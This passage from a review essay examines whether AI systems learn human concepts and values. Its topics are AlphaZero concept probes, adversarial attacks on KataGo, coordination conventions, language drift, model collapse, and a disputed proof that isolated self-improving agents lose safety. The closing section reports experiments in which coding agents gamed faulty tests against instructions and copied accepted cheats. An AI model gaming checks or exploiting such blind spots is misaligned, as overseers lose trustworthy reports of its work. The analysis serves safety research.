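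Going from pictures to words is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, showed that it could work in small cases. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, then tried it on tens of thousands of pictures and captions, with no picture's own caption in the collection. Their program sorts the pictures and the captions into 30 groups each, then pairs picture groups with caption groups so that the distances among the picture groups match those among the caption groups as closely as possible. This gives a rough translation, which the program refines by repeatedly tentatively matching individual pictures with captions and adjusting the translation to fit.

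The error measure is the share of captions that rank ahead of the right one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average error was 0.154, which means that about 1,540 of 10,000 captions would rank ahead of the right one, compared with about 6 for CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. The rough translation still labeled 47.4% of pictures correctly in a test with ten categories.

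Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, reduced the error by combining several vision networks' representations of the same pictures, and several language models' representations of the same captions, before matching the two sets. The method failed in 68 of 105 trials when it used one pair of networks at a time, but never failed with the combined representations. The average error fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099. Accuracy in labeling pictures from ten datasets was still only 19.6%, up from 10.9%.

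These results weaken one part of Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They suggest that an octopus that knew only how people use words could get some help in telling a coconut from a rock if it also had a network that had learned from pictures. They also suggest that structure is more informative in practice than Putnam's permutation argument might lead us to expect. Putnam could rearrange the things that words refer to because he rearranged the relations along with them. The translation programs keep one relation fixed, the similarity of items within each network, so most rearrangements of the captions would no longer fit the pictures. But the programs need vectors from both networks, so the results don't show that the language model's states were about coconuts before anyone connected the two networks.

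### Color without sight

Color is the clearest case of text carrying information about how things look. Huh and colleagues arranged colors according to how language models represent them. The result resembled both the arrangement in human perception and one they derived from which colors occur together in photographs. A model can therefore learn that orange is closer to red than to blue without seeing any of them.

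Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight understood and responded to color concepts much as sighted people do. So sight isn't necessary for knowing how colors relate to one another, and what other people say is an obvious source of that knowledge. Someone who has only heard about red may still not fully grasp it, as Chalmers's talker illustrates.

However, a blind person is far less cut off from the world than a text-only model. They can feel a ripe tomato, and they learned to speak among people who answered them. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and sensations inside the body can provide some of the same knowledge as vision. They add that many studies of this kind test only a narrow range of words, such as color words. The studies therefore show that people can learn concepts without one sense, but not that a learner could do so without any senses.

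In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Huh and colleagues expect that such a person couldn't do it immediately but would soon learn to connect sight with touch. They cite a 2011 study in which children born blind learned this quickly after gaining sight. A text-only model given a camera might also need relatively few examples. In experiments by Schnaus and colleagues (2026), a hundred or fewer matched pairs of pictures and captions improved the rough translation considerably.

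### Reference and motives

Suppose a future text-only model matched people on all 18 of Xu and colleagues' scales, and its vectors aligned perfectly with a vision network's. Piantadosi and Hill could say that it had our concepts, since they think a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. But the match wouldn't determine what the model's states refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough, because something must also determine what a state represents.

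The disjunction problem is that what a state responds to may not determine what it represents. A network state that responds to dogs, and also to foxes at dusk, might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Finding a similar state in a second network doesn't help, because both may respond to the same foxes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that a better test would examine how a network uses its states in a task, which is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to function.

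The match would be even weaker evidence of what the model pursues. GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad things are correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings, but a person needs that kind of knowledge both to choose a gift and to plan a cruel joke.

All these networks also learned from text and photographs that people produced. People photograph and write about what interests them, so the agreement between vision and language may be due as much to human attention as to the structure of the world. A system that learned without human examples would be a better test of what can be learned from the world alone.

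## Does self-play yield human concepts and conventions?

AlphaZero comes close to being such a system. It learned chess from the rules and its own games, and people have written about chess for so long that researchers know which human concepts to look for inside AlphaZero. Self-play recovers much of what people know about a game, with some strange gaps. It is much worse at recovering conventions, because the game itself doesn't favor one convention over another.

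### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players use. They treated a concept as a rule that gives every position a number. "Has both bishops", for instance, is 1 if the player has both and 0 otherwise, while king safety is a graded score. They took many of these rules from the chess program Stockfish and added 116 of their own.

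For each concept and each layer of the network, they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to recover the concept's number from the values z inside that layer:

g(z) = w · z + b.

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. A formula this simple can't compute much about chess by itself. If it predicts king safety well in new positions, and much better than the same formula does from the board alone, the network is probably computing king safety.

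Many human concepts passed this test, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. In a million-step training run, most scores stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose sharply. The network mostly learned what the pieces are worth between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and it adopted standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000. Mobility and king safety had little influence on its forecasts until about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the piece values that best explained those forecasts were close to the ones people commonly use.

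Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, although chess is an easy case for it. AlphaZero and human players have the same pieces, rules and goal, so a queen is worth more than a pawn to both.

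A probe shows only a correlation, so it can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it, as McGrath and colleagues point out in their 2021 preprint. The Othello-GPT researchers, by contrast, changed the network's internal states and watched its moves change. McGrath and colleagues also found some concepts, many of them about pawns, hard or impossible to recover, perhaps because the penalty on the probe's weights makes it miss concepts that involve many pieces.

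As AlphaZero grew stronger, its internal activations matched Stockfish's score for threats increasingly well, then less well. Such a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaZero's concept is strange. In the 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score most overestimated White's advantage, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange. AlphaZero's network seems to account for the coming capture, which Stockfish handles in a separate search.

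### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A probe can find only concepts that people have already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted to find concepts that human players lack. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search chose with worse sequences that it had also explored, and looked for a vector v such that

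v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the network's internal values t moves into the chosen sequence, and z⁻ₜ for the values at the same point in a worse one. The vector therefore represents something the chosen plan has more of. Reversing the inequality finds something the plan has less of. Many vectors satisfy the condition, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size.

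Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the concepts they found. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if this helped the earlier version find the right moves in new positions. They also required that the earlier version seldom agreed with the finished one before this training, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the teaching test, because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did.

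Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

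Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead, so the retreat only seems to waste a move. Without that weakness, White would be lost. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but one grandmaster called a related plan "not natural".

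Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters might have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had learned to look for surprising moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to separate these explanations. The teaching test also selected for concepts that another learner could pick up, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn. Schut and colleagues also found it hard to describe what the examples of a concept had in common, even when the grandmasters had learned it.

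*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The paper describes this as a drift toward "alien representations". A less dramatic explanation is that the deeper layers are used to choose a move, which no longer requires the concept in a simple form. McGrath and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the drop in some concept scores in AlphaZero's later layers.

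### A blind spot in Go

In the board game Go, players capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that learned mainly through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. The second program loses to human amateurs, but it regularly beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

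KataGo typically forecast a win with more than 99% confidence for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Human players can easily see the danger. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat KataGo without computer help. Other people have used it against several other leading programs.

Self-play could have preserved this mistake. If KataGo wrongly predicts that a ring of its stones is safe, its opponent, a copy, makes the same prediction and doesn't try to capture the ring. The ring survives, KataGo wins, and training treats the prediction as correct. Under the rules of Go, a safe group is different from one that a similar player wouldn't capture, but a copy that makes the same mistake seldom creates a position that shows the difference.

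The missing positions don't fully explain why KataGo loses, because adding them to its training didn't eliminate the weakness. Its developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with dangerous rings, and KataGo learned to beat the original attacker. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that newly trained attackers could still defeat it, some with only a slight variation on the same trick.

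Tseng and colleagues then tried two other repairs. They trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. It could beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but when it played at a strong level, it still lost most of its games to a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had trouble with rings, but the new program had the same weakness.

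They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since playing only against an equal that reasons the same way may discourage exploration. That could explain how the mistake arose, but the repaired programs had encountered many dangerous rings and still didn't acquire the general concept. The programs seem to have learned particular kinds of ring instead, though to a person the variations look similar and are about equally easy to defend against.

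This differs from the question of whether a machine shares our concept of cruelty, because the rules of Go are enough to show that KataGo is wrong. KataGo could have learned this from self-play, without any human examples, but it played at a superhuman level for years without doing so.

### Where the rules can't settle the answer

Different training runs of AlphaZero also settled on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic chess opening, Black has two popular third moves, one with a knight and one with a pawn, that many experts now consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues found that two of four runs gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave the pawn move nearly the same probability.

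That does no harm in chess, where a player doesn't need the opponent to have the same favorite, but it can be disastrous in a cooperative game. Suppose two players in separate rooms each press a red or a blue button, and both score a point if they press the same color.

| | Partner presses red | Partner presses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Player presses red | 1 | 0 |
| Player presses blue | 0 | 1 |

If the partner presses red with probability q, pressing red earns q on average and pressing blue earns 1 − q. Self-play therefore strengthens whichever color the copies press slightly more often at the start, until they always press it and score 1. But separately trained systems are equally likely to settle on either color, so their average score across many pairs is 0.5, no better than pressing at random.

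Neither more training nor more intelligence would help. A superhuman player can work out that a queen is in danger, but it can't work out from the button game which color its partner has learned to press. People solve problems like this by relying on a shared history.

### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another hints about colors and numbers as they try to build five stacks, one for each color, in numerical order. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), programs trained by self-play can reach superhuman scores with their training partners, but they easily learn private codes that don't work with anyone else. For example, a hint of "blue" might mean "play your first card from the left", but a newcomer would take it as information about which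 cards are blue.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) changed the training to discourage such codes. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when one player follows policy π₁ and the other follows π₂. Self-play looks for policies that make J(π₁, π₂) as high as possible. Other-play instead maximizes the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game essentially unchanged, such as swapping red and blue.

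In the button game, a player who always presses red now scores only 0.5, because the partner's red is the player's blue half the time. If we add a green button that gives both players 0.9 points when they both press it, self-play can still score higher with red or blue, which earn a full point. Other-play favors green, because relabeling red and blue doesn't affect it. Two systems trained separately with other-play would both press green and score 0.9 the first time they played together. Without the green button, other-play couldn't help them, since nothing would distinguish red from blue.

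In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the colors that one player sees at the start of each game, so any code based on a particular color fails. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that programs trained this way tend to hint at a card's number to signal that the card is safe to play. Numbers can carry a signal because they aren't interchangeable, since a 1 has to be played before a 2. The partner often plays the card without knowing its color.

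"Other-Play" reports that the resulting programs coordinated better with both people and unfamiliar programs. But the designers have to specify which relabelings leave the game unchanged, and the number signal is only one possible convention. The 2022 work also produced a program that signals with colors. Training it was difficult without a temporary bonus for color hints, but once trained, it could play the game with that convention. The 2023 paper still describes coordination between strangers in Hanabi as difficult.

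### Cooking with people

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and have to stay out of each other's way. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll et al. (2019) built a simple version of the game and a program that imitates human players. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the imitation human they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with it. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The better agents gained mainly by adapting to what their partner did.

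A natural next step is to train an agent with many different artificial partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how this can fail. In its example, a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup. The agent's training partners all made onion soup to get high scores, so the agent ignores the person's plan and adds onions, and the mixed soup scores zero.

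This goes beyond a clash of conventions because the person wants something that the game's reward doesn't favor. Training with partners who differ only in how they pursue the reward won't teach the agent about that preference. The paper recommends including partners with preferences that lower their score, but someone still has to think of the kinds of preference that people might have.

Agents have since become good partners for people in at least one simulated kitchen. In a user study, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, an agent trained on a varied set of conventions. It was the only agent to beat 3.25, the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

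The study also examined 5,000 situations that the agent met while cooking with people. Only 2,349 matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%. The agent may therefore have done well partly because it had practiced in many situations, without having found the one convention that people use. Such broad practice is practical in a small kitchen, where two cooks can move around each other in a limited number of ways, but Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and alliances, has far more conventions to cover.

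### Languages invented from nothing

In the Hanabi experiments, the rules at least supply words such as "blue". In research on emergent language, agents start with signals that have no meaning and a task they can't complete without communicating. The languages they develop needn't resemble human language. Wu and Xiao (2026) note in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* that nobody designs these languages for people to read, so researchers have to work out what the signals mean by blocking or changing them and examining the agents' internal states.

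In their own experiment, two agents each receive a secret number from 0 to 2. Each agent also has a context number c, which its partner can't see. At step t, an agent has to choose the action

(partner's secret number + c + t) mod 3,

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. If the partner's number is 2, the agent's context is 4 and the step is 3, the sum is 9 and the right action is 0. The agent can't work this out unless its partner communicates the 2. It has six signals for this purpose and can also stay silent.

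The agents' signals came to carry information mainly about the sender's own number. If each number gets a different signal, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible codes, many more options than in the button game, and again they all work equally well. Two agents that had never met would have a 1 in 120 chance of using the same code if each had picked one at random.

Wu and Xiao also gave each agent a copy of its own last message, which they replaced with a random signal a quarter of the time. The agents learned to detect when the copy didn't match what they had meant to send, and to change what they sent next. They couldn't have learned this without the copies. Wu and Xiao are interested in this behavior because some theories of consciousness involve self-monitoring, but they don't claim that the agents experience anything.

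They describe the exchanges as linguistic practices, and the signals meet some conditions philosophers have proposed for meaning. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a signal could refer to the sender's number because training kept it because it carried that information. An agent can also make a mistake by the pair's own standard. If it sends the signal for 1 when its number is 2, its partner acts wrongly and both lose reward. Without any human text, the agents developed a very small version of the mutual correction that Kripke thought meaning requires.

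People still designed the task, the signals and the reward, so Wu and Xiao say that their agents have minimal rather than no exposure to human influence. They leave open whether languages that emerge this way would develop the structures that language models learn from human text. For more complex languages, they suggest training a language model on both the agents' messages and human writing to translate between the two. Such a model might be able to translate "my number is 2", but these agents have had no reason to develop a signal for "cruel".

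## Do meanings and values drift when a system learns from its own output?

Unlike agents that invent a language from nothing, a language model starts with the human meanings of English words and with habits learned from people. If it keeps learning from its own output, or from interactions with copies of itself, it could lose both.

### English as a private code

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a program on dialogues in which people bargained over books, hats and balls. They then let two copies bargain with each other for points, which depended on the deal and not on whether the sentences were English. When both copies kept learning, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one copy fixed. Press reports that summer quoted a line from Facebook's bargaining programs, "balls have zero to me to me to me".

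In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied the problem with two translation programs, one turning French into English and the other turning that English into German. Both had learned from human translations, but further training rewarded them only for getting the German right, and the English deteriorated. This could happen if, for example, the first program translated the French word for dog as "cat" and the second had learned to translate "cat" into the German word for dog. The pair would still receive the full reward.

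A penalty for improbable English keeps the sentences fluent but doesn't ensure that they preserve the meaning of the French. "The cat is asleep" is fluent even if the French sentence was about a dog. Lee, Cho and Kiela therefore also required the English sentence to identify the matching photograph. Combining the two measures worked best.

Drift can also happen while grammar and dictionary meanings stay the same. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) described pragmatic drift, in which a speaker and a listener adapt to each other until the listener interprets an ordinary sentence in a way a person wouldn't. They trained a system to choose among sentences proposed by a fixed language model. This protects the grammar, but the choice of sentence can still become a code.

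These remedies keep some human material in training. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried to use less of it. They copy an agent that already knows English, train the copy in the game until it gets better at the task, and have it write example sentences. The original agent then imitates those examples for a while, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that a quick learner picks up the regular parts of the copy's language and misses its odd private codes. The method reduced drift in the translation game and improved the agents' scores. A follow-up paper found that the agents still came to assign lower probability to human sentences, and that continuing to train them on human text helped.

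### Model collapse

Language drift comes from a reward that doesn't score the words themselves, but a model that imitates its own output can deteriorate without any reward. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, the first on Wikipedia articles and each later one on text written by the model before it. Given a passage about medieval church building, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

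Each model trains on only a finite sample of its predecessor's output, and rare things are the most likely to be missing from a sample. The next model then produces them even less often. Shumailov and colleagues call this early collapse. In late collapse, the models' output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

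Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made that last observation into a reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They worked out the case of fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the first model's error. If each generation's data replaces everything before it, the error after n generations is nE. If the original data stays and each generation's output is added to it, the error is at most

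E (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.64E. After 20 generations, the error would be 20 times the first model's in one case and at most 1.6 times in the other. Experiments with language models and image models also showed that accumulating data prevented the collapse.

But the accumulated data keeps growing, so training on all of it takes more compute each time. When Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) limited each generation to a fixed-size sample of that data, performance got worse again, though slowly. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified learning problem that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from helping. Keeping the original data therefore prevents runaway degradation, and researchers now debate how much mixing in synthetic data harms performance.

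AlphaZero learned only from its own games and kept getting stronger because the rules scored each game correctly. Without such a check, a system can end up training on its own errors. Suppose a language model asks itself for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" six times out of ten. If training rewards the most common answer, the model will give that wrong answer even more often. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) list the known risk that majority voting can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong.

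They also report that the gains from self-training stop early. One seven-billion-parameter mathematics model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of learning from its own answers, but further rounds added little or lowered it. Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Dr. Zero*, where one model writes questions and another learns to answer them with a search engine. Their larger model's average scores in three successive rounds were 0.366, 0.372 and 0.360.

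A model's output is also less varied when it works without outside examples. Yu and colleagues asked several models to invent 1,000 questions each and estimated the number of distinct kinds. The highest estimate without examples was 12.0. It rose to 29.1 when the prompts drew on a whole collection of existing tasks.

The same review warns that loops could strengthen unsafe reasoning, such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner's remark about outsmarting humans. This is a prediction about later rounds, and the review did not measure the effect.

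### The claim that isolated agents cannot stay safe

Safe behavior might be one of the rare things that a system loses when it learns from its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, stay completely isolated and remain as safe as it was at the start.

They describe the agents in round t by a distribution P_t, which gives the probability of every text the agents might produce. The safety distribution, π*, gives each text the probability it should have by human standards of safety. Nobody could write π* down, so it serves only as a fixed reference. Nearly all of its probability falls on a set S of safe texts. The agents' distance from the standard is

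D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / P_t(z)],

added up over all texts z. This is 0 when the two distributions agree, and it grows when the agents seldom produce texts that the standard calls for.

Isolation also has an exact definition. If Θ_t stands for the settings of all the agents in round t, the system is isolated when

P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, π*) = P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t).

Once we know the agents' current settings, knowing the human standard doesn't help us predict their next ones. People may have trained the agents carefully before the first round, but nobody corrects them afterwards.

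In each round, the system draws N texts from the agents' pooled output, possibly after the agents have filtered it themselves. Every agent then adjusts its settings to make those N texts as probable as it can. A kind of text with probability q is missing from the whole sample with probability

(1 − q)^N.

A safe behavior with probability 0.001, such as a warning needed only in an unusual emergency, has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If its probability stayed the same, it would almost certainly be missing from at least one of 20 such rounds. With 10,000 samples per round, the chance that it is missing from a given round falls to about 0.005%, so the risk depends heavily on how much the agents write between updates.

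When a behavior is missing from a round of training, nothing in that round directly supports it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the behavior fades, and that the system either produces more unsafe text or narrows to a few safe replies. Both outcomes increase the distance from π*.

### What the proof leaves out

The part of the argument that sounds most like a law of nature uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. It says that processing a message can't add information about where the message came from. A photocopy of a photocopy can't be sharper than the first copy. Applied to isolated agents, it gives

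I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one uncertain quantity tells us about another.

The theorem's inequality is "less than or equal to", so it rules out an increase in information but allows the amount to stay the same. A system that changes nothing keeps all its information, and one that learns a great deal about chess could too. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the claim in the paper's introduction that information decreases with every round.

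Another problem is that π* is a fixed reference. Nothing can carry information about a quantity that has only one possible value, so both sides of the inequality are zero in every round. Treating the human standard as unknown, one of many that people might have had, could fix this, but the inequality would still allow the information to stay constant.

A system also doesn't need new information about the standard to follow it better. Suppose 10 of every 100 texts the agents write are unsafe, and the agents can recognize nine of them. If they remove those nine before training, one unsafe text remains among 91, and the unsafe share falls from 10% to about 1%. The filter relies only on what the agents already know, so the loop meets the definition of isolation. A filter that good may be hard to build and maintain, but it is mathematically possible.

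The decline itself comes from an added assumption. Wang and colleagues suppose that if a behavior and everything similar to it are missing from the sample, its expected probability afterwards is at most

(1 − η) P_t(A) + r_N,

where A is the behavior, η is some fraction between 0 and 1, and r_N is a remainder that they don't specify. If the remainder is small, this says that unpracticed behaviors fade. That is plausible, and it resembles catastrophic forgetting, but it is close to the conclusion they wanted to prove. Networks also generalize. A model that practices refusing one kind of dangerous request might get better at refusing another that never came up.

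The theorem also applies only once some important part of safe behavior has already become very rare among the agents. An initially safe system would get to that point if training started to concentrate on a narrow range of output, but the theorem does not establish that this happens.

Finally, their measure counts any loss of variety as a loss of safety. A system that answered every message with the same polite refusal would be useless and very far from π*, but most people wouldn't call it dangerous.

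The argument still describes well one way that safety could erode, and gives a reason to look for it, but it doesn't prove that this erosion is unavoidable. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats it similarly, as a design constraint and not "a universal empirical law". *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve safety.

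### Were the tested loops isolated?

Wang and colleagues also ran two self-improving systems for 20 rounds, both built on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. One was modeled on Dr. Zero and used reinforcement learning. The other, modeled on EvolveR, stored summaries of the agents' conversations in a memory.

After each round, the researchers made 50 dangerous requests, adding strings of characters that an automated search had found to weaken a model's refusals. In the reinforcement learning system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the attacks succeeded more often. The system also chose the true answer less often on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The memory system's resistance to attack declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

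A starting score of 3.6 means the attacks already worked quite well on the untouched model. The half-point rise is still a real change for the worse, but it does not by itself show that isolation caused it.

As Yue and colleagues published it, Dr. Zero relies on outside text. Both of its models search English Wikipedia, and every question starts from a document. In a shortened run, removing these starting documents lowered the average score from 0.304 to 0.245. *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards its agent for matching reference answers to existing sets of questions, and the agent can consult an outside source of facts. Wang and colleagues describe a different arrangement for the memory system, in which agents discuss a topic with one another, but they don't say whether they removed the outside sources from either design.

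The loops don't meet the formal definition of isolation, because Wikipedia contains plenty of information about what people consider harmful and the definition has no exception for that. A defender could still say that the loops were isolated in the sense that matters, since Wikipedia doesn't correct anyone's behavior.

The experiment also has no control. To conclude that isolation made the model less safe, we'd want to see the same model stay safe through the same 20 rounds with some outside correction. We'd also want to test a version trained on ordinary human questions. That version might become less safe too, since Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that training models to search made them less safe even when the training used existing questions and reference answers.

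Other studies do support the broader worry that self-improvement makes agents less safe. *SEABench* (2026) compared self-improving agents with otherwise similar agents that didn't change, and found the self-improving ones significantly more vulnerable under stress tests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps, and their safety declined even when they learned only from harmless tasks. The main cause seemed to be the agents' stored experience of carrying out tasks, which may make them more willing to comply with requests, including harmful ones.

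That explanation has little to do with rare behaviors vanishing from a sample, and it would apply whether or not people were involved. None of these experiments compares a closed loop with the same loop plus a little outside correction, a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

### Moltbook

Wang and colleagues took their most vivid evidence from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans, called Crustafarianism. Others joined a thread on destroying human civilization or discussed replacing English with a system of 256 logical symbols. They call Moltbook a closed system and present these episodes as examples of what happens when people stop correcting machines.

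*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and can also post through the agent's account. This human input makes the agents a questionable example of a closed system. When an agent announces a new faith, it could be following instructions, or a person could have typed the announcement.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell these cases apart by when agents posted. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, which suggests the agent was running on a timer. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give more than 1, which suggests a person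 was prompting it.

Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by people. Li then looked for the origins of six viral episodes, including the religion and the declarations of hostility toward humanity. None started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four traced back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one followed from the platform's suggestions, and one was mixed.

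A security breach provided a partial check. It took the site down for 44 hours, and people then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. This shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, though those owners didn't necessarily write the posts.

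Timing is a rough guide to human influence in other ways. It didn't correlate with promotional language or with the characteristics of the owners' accounts, two other possible signs of it. Li takes this to mean that the signs measure different things, but it could also mean that some of them don't measure human influence well. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be following a person's instructions to preach about lobsters, so the method could underestimate human influence as well as overestimate it.

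Even so, the study is enough to undermine Moltbook as evidence of drift. Because people may have started the episodes in question, the forum can't be used to show what agents do without people. Moltbook also lacks the retraining that the proof describes, since posting on a forum doesn't by itself change a model's parameters.

Results from larger surveys of the forum are more mixed. 10a Labs classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful, mostly for manipulative rhetoric, a category it acknowledges may be too broad. Only 1.48% of all posts were explicitly malicious. These figures don't measure whether the agents were getting worse.

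*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' posts and comments with the personalities in their profiles. The average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 after a week, but pairing profiles with other agents' writing at random gave a typical score of 0.491. The agents' writing had little to do with their profiles even on the first day, so it had little room to drift away from them.

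The same study found agents objecting to one another's behavior. When automated posts about minting tokens flooded the site, about a third of the 886 posts in other communities that discussed them were complaints. This is some evidence against the claim that agents left to themselves go along with whatever the others say, although here too some of the complaints may have come from people.

### Cheating that spreads without training

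Controlled experiments avoid the question of who wrote the posts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 of them, with about 20,000 agents built on released models whose settings never changed. Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

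When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever it recognized the faulty test. Other agents could read a file of their teammates' submissions. When the file contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. The results are consistent with agents copying partly because they treat acceptance as permission and partly because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

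Vaid also linked agents into networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. Without any labels, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. In smaller teams, though, most agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

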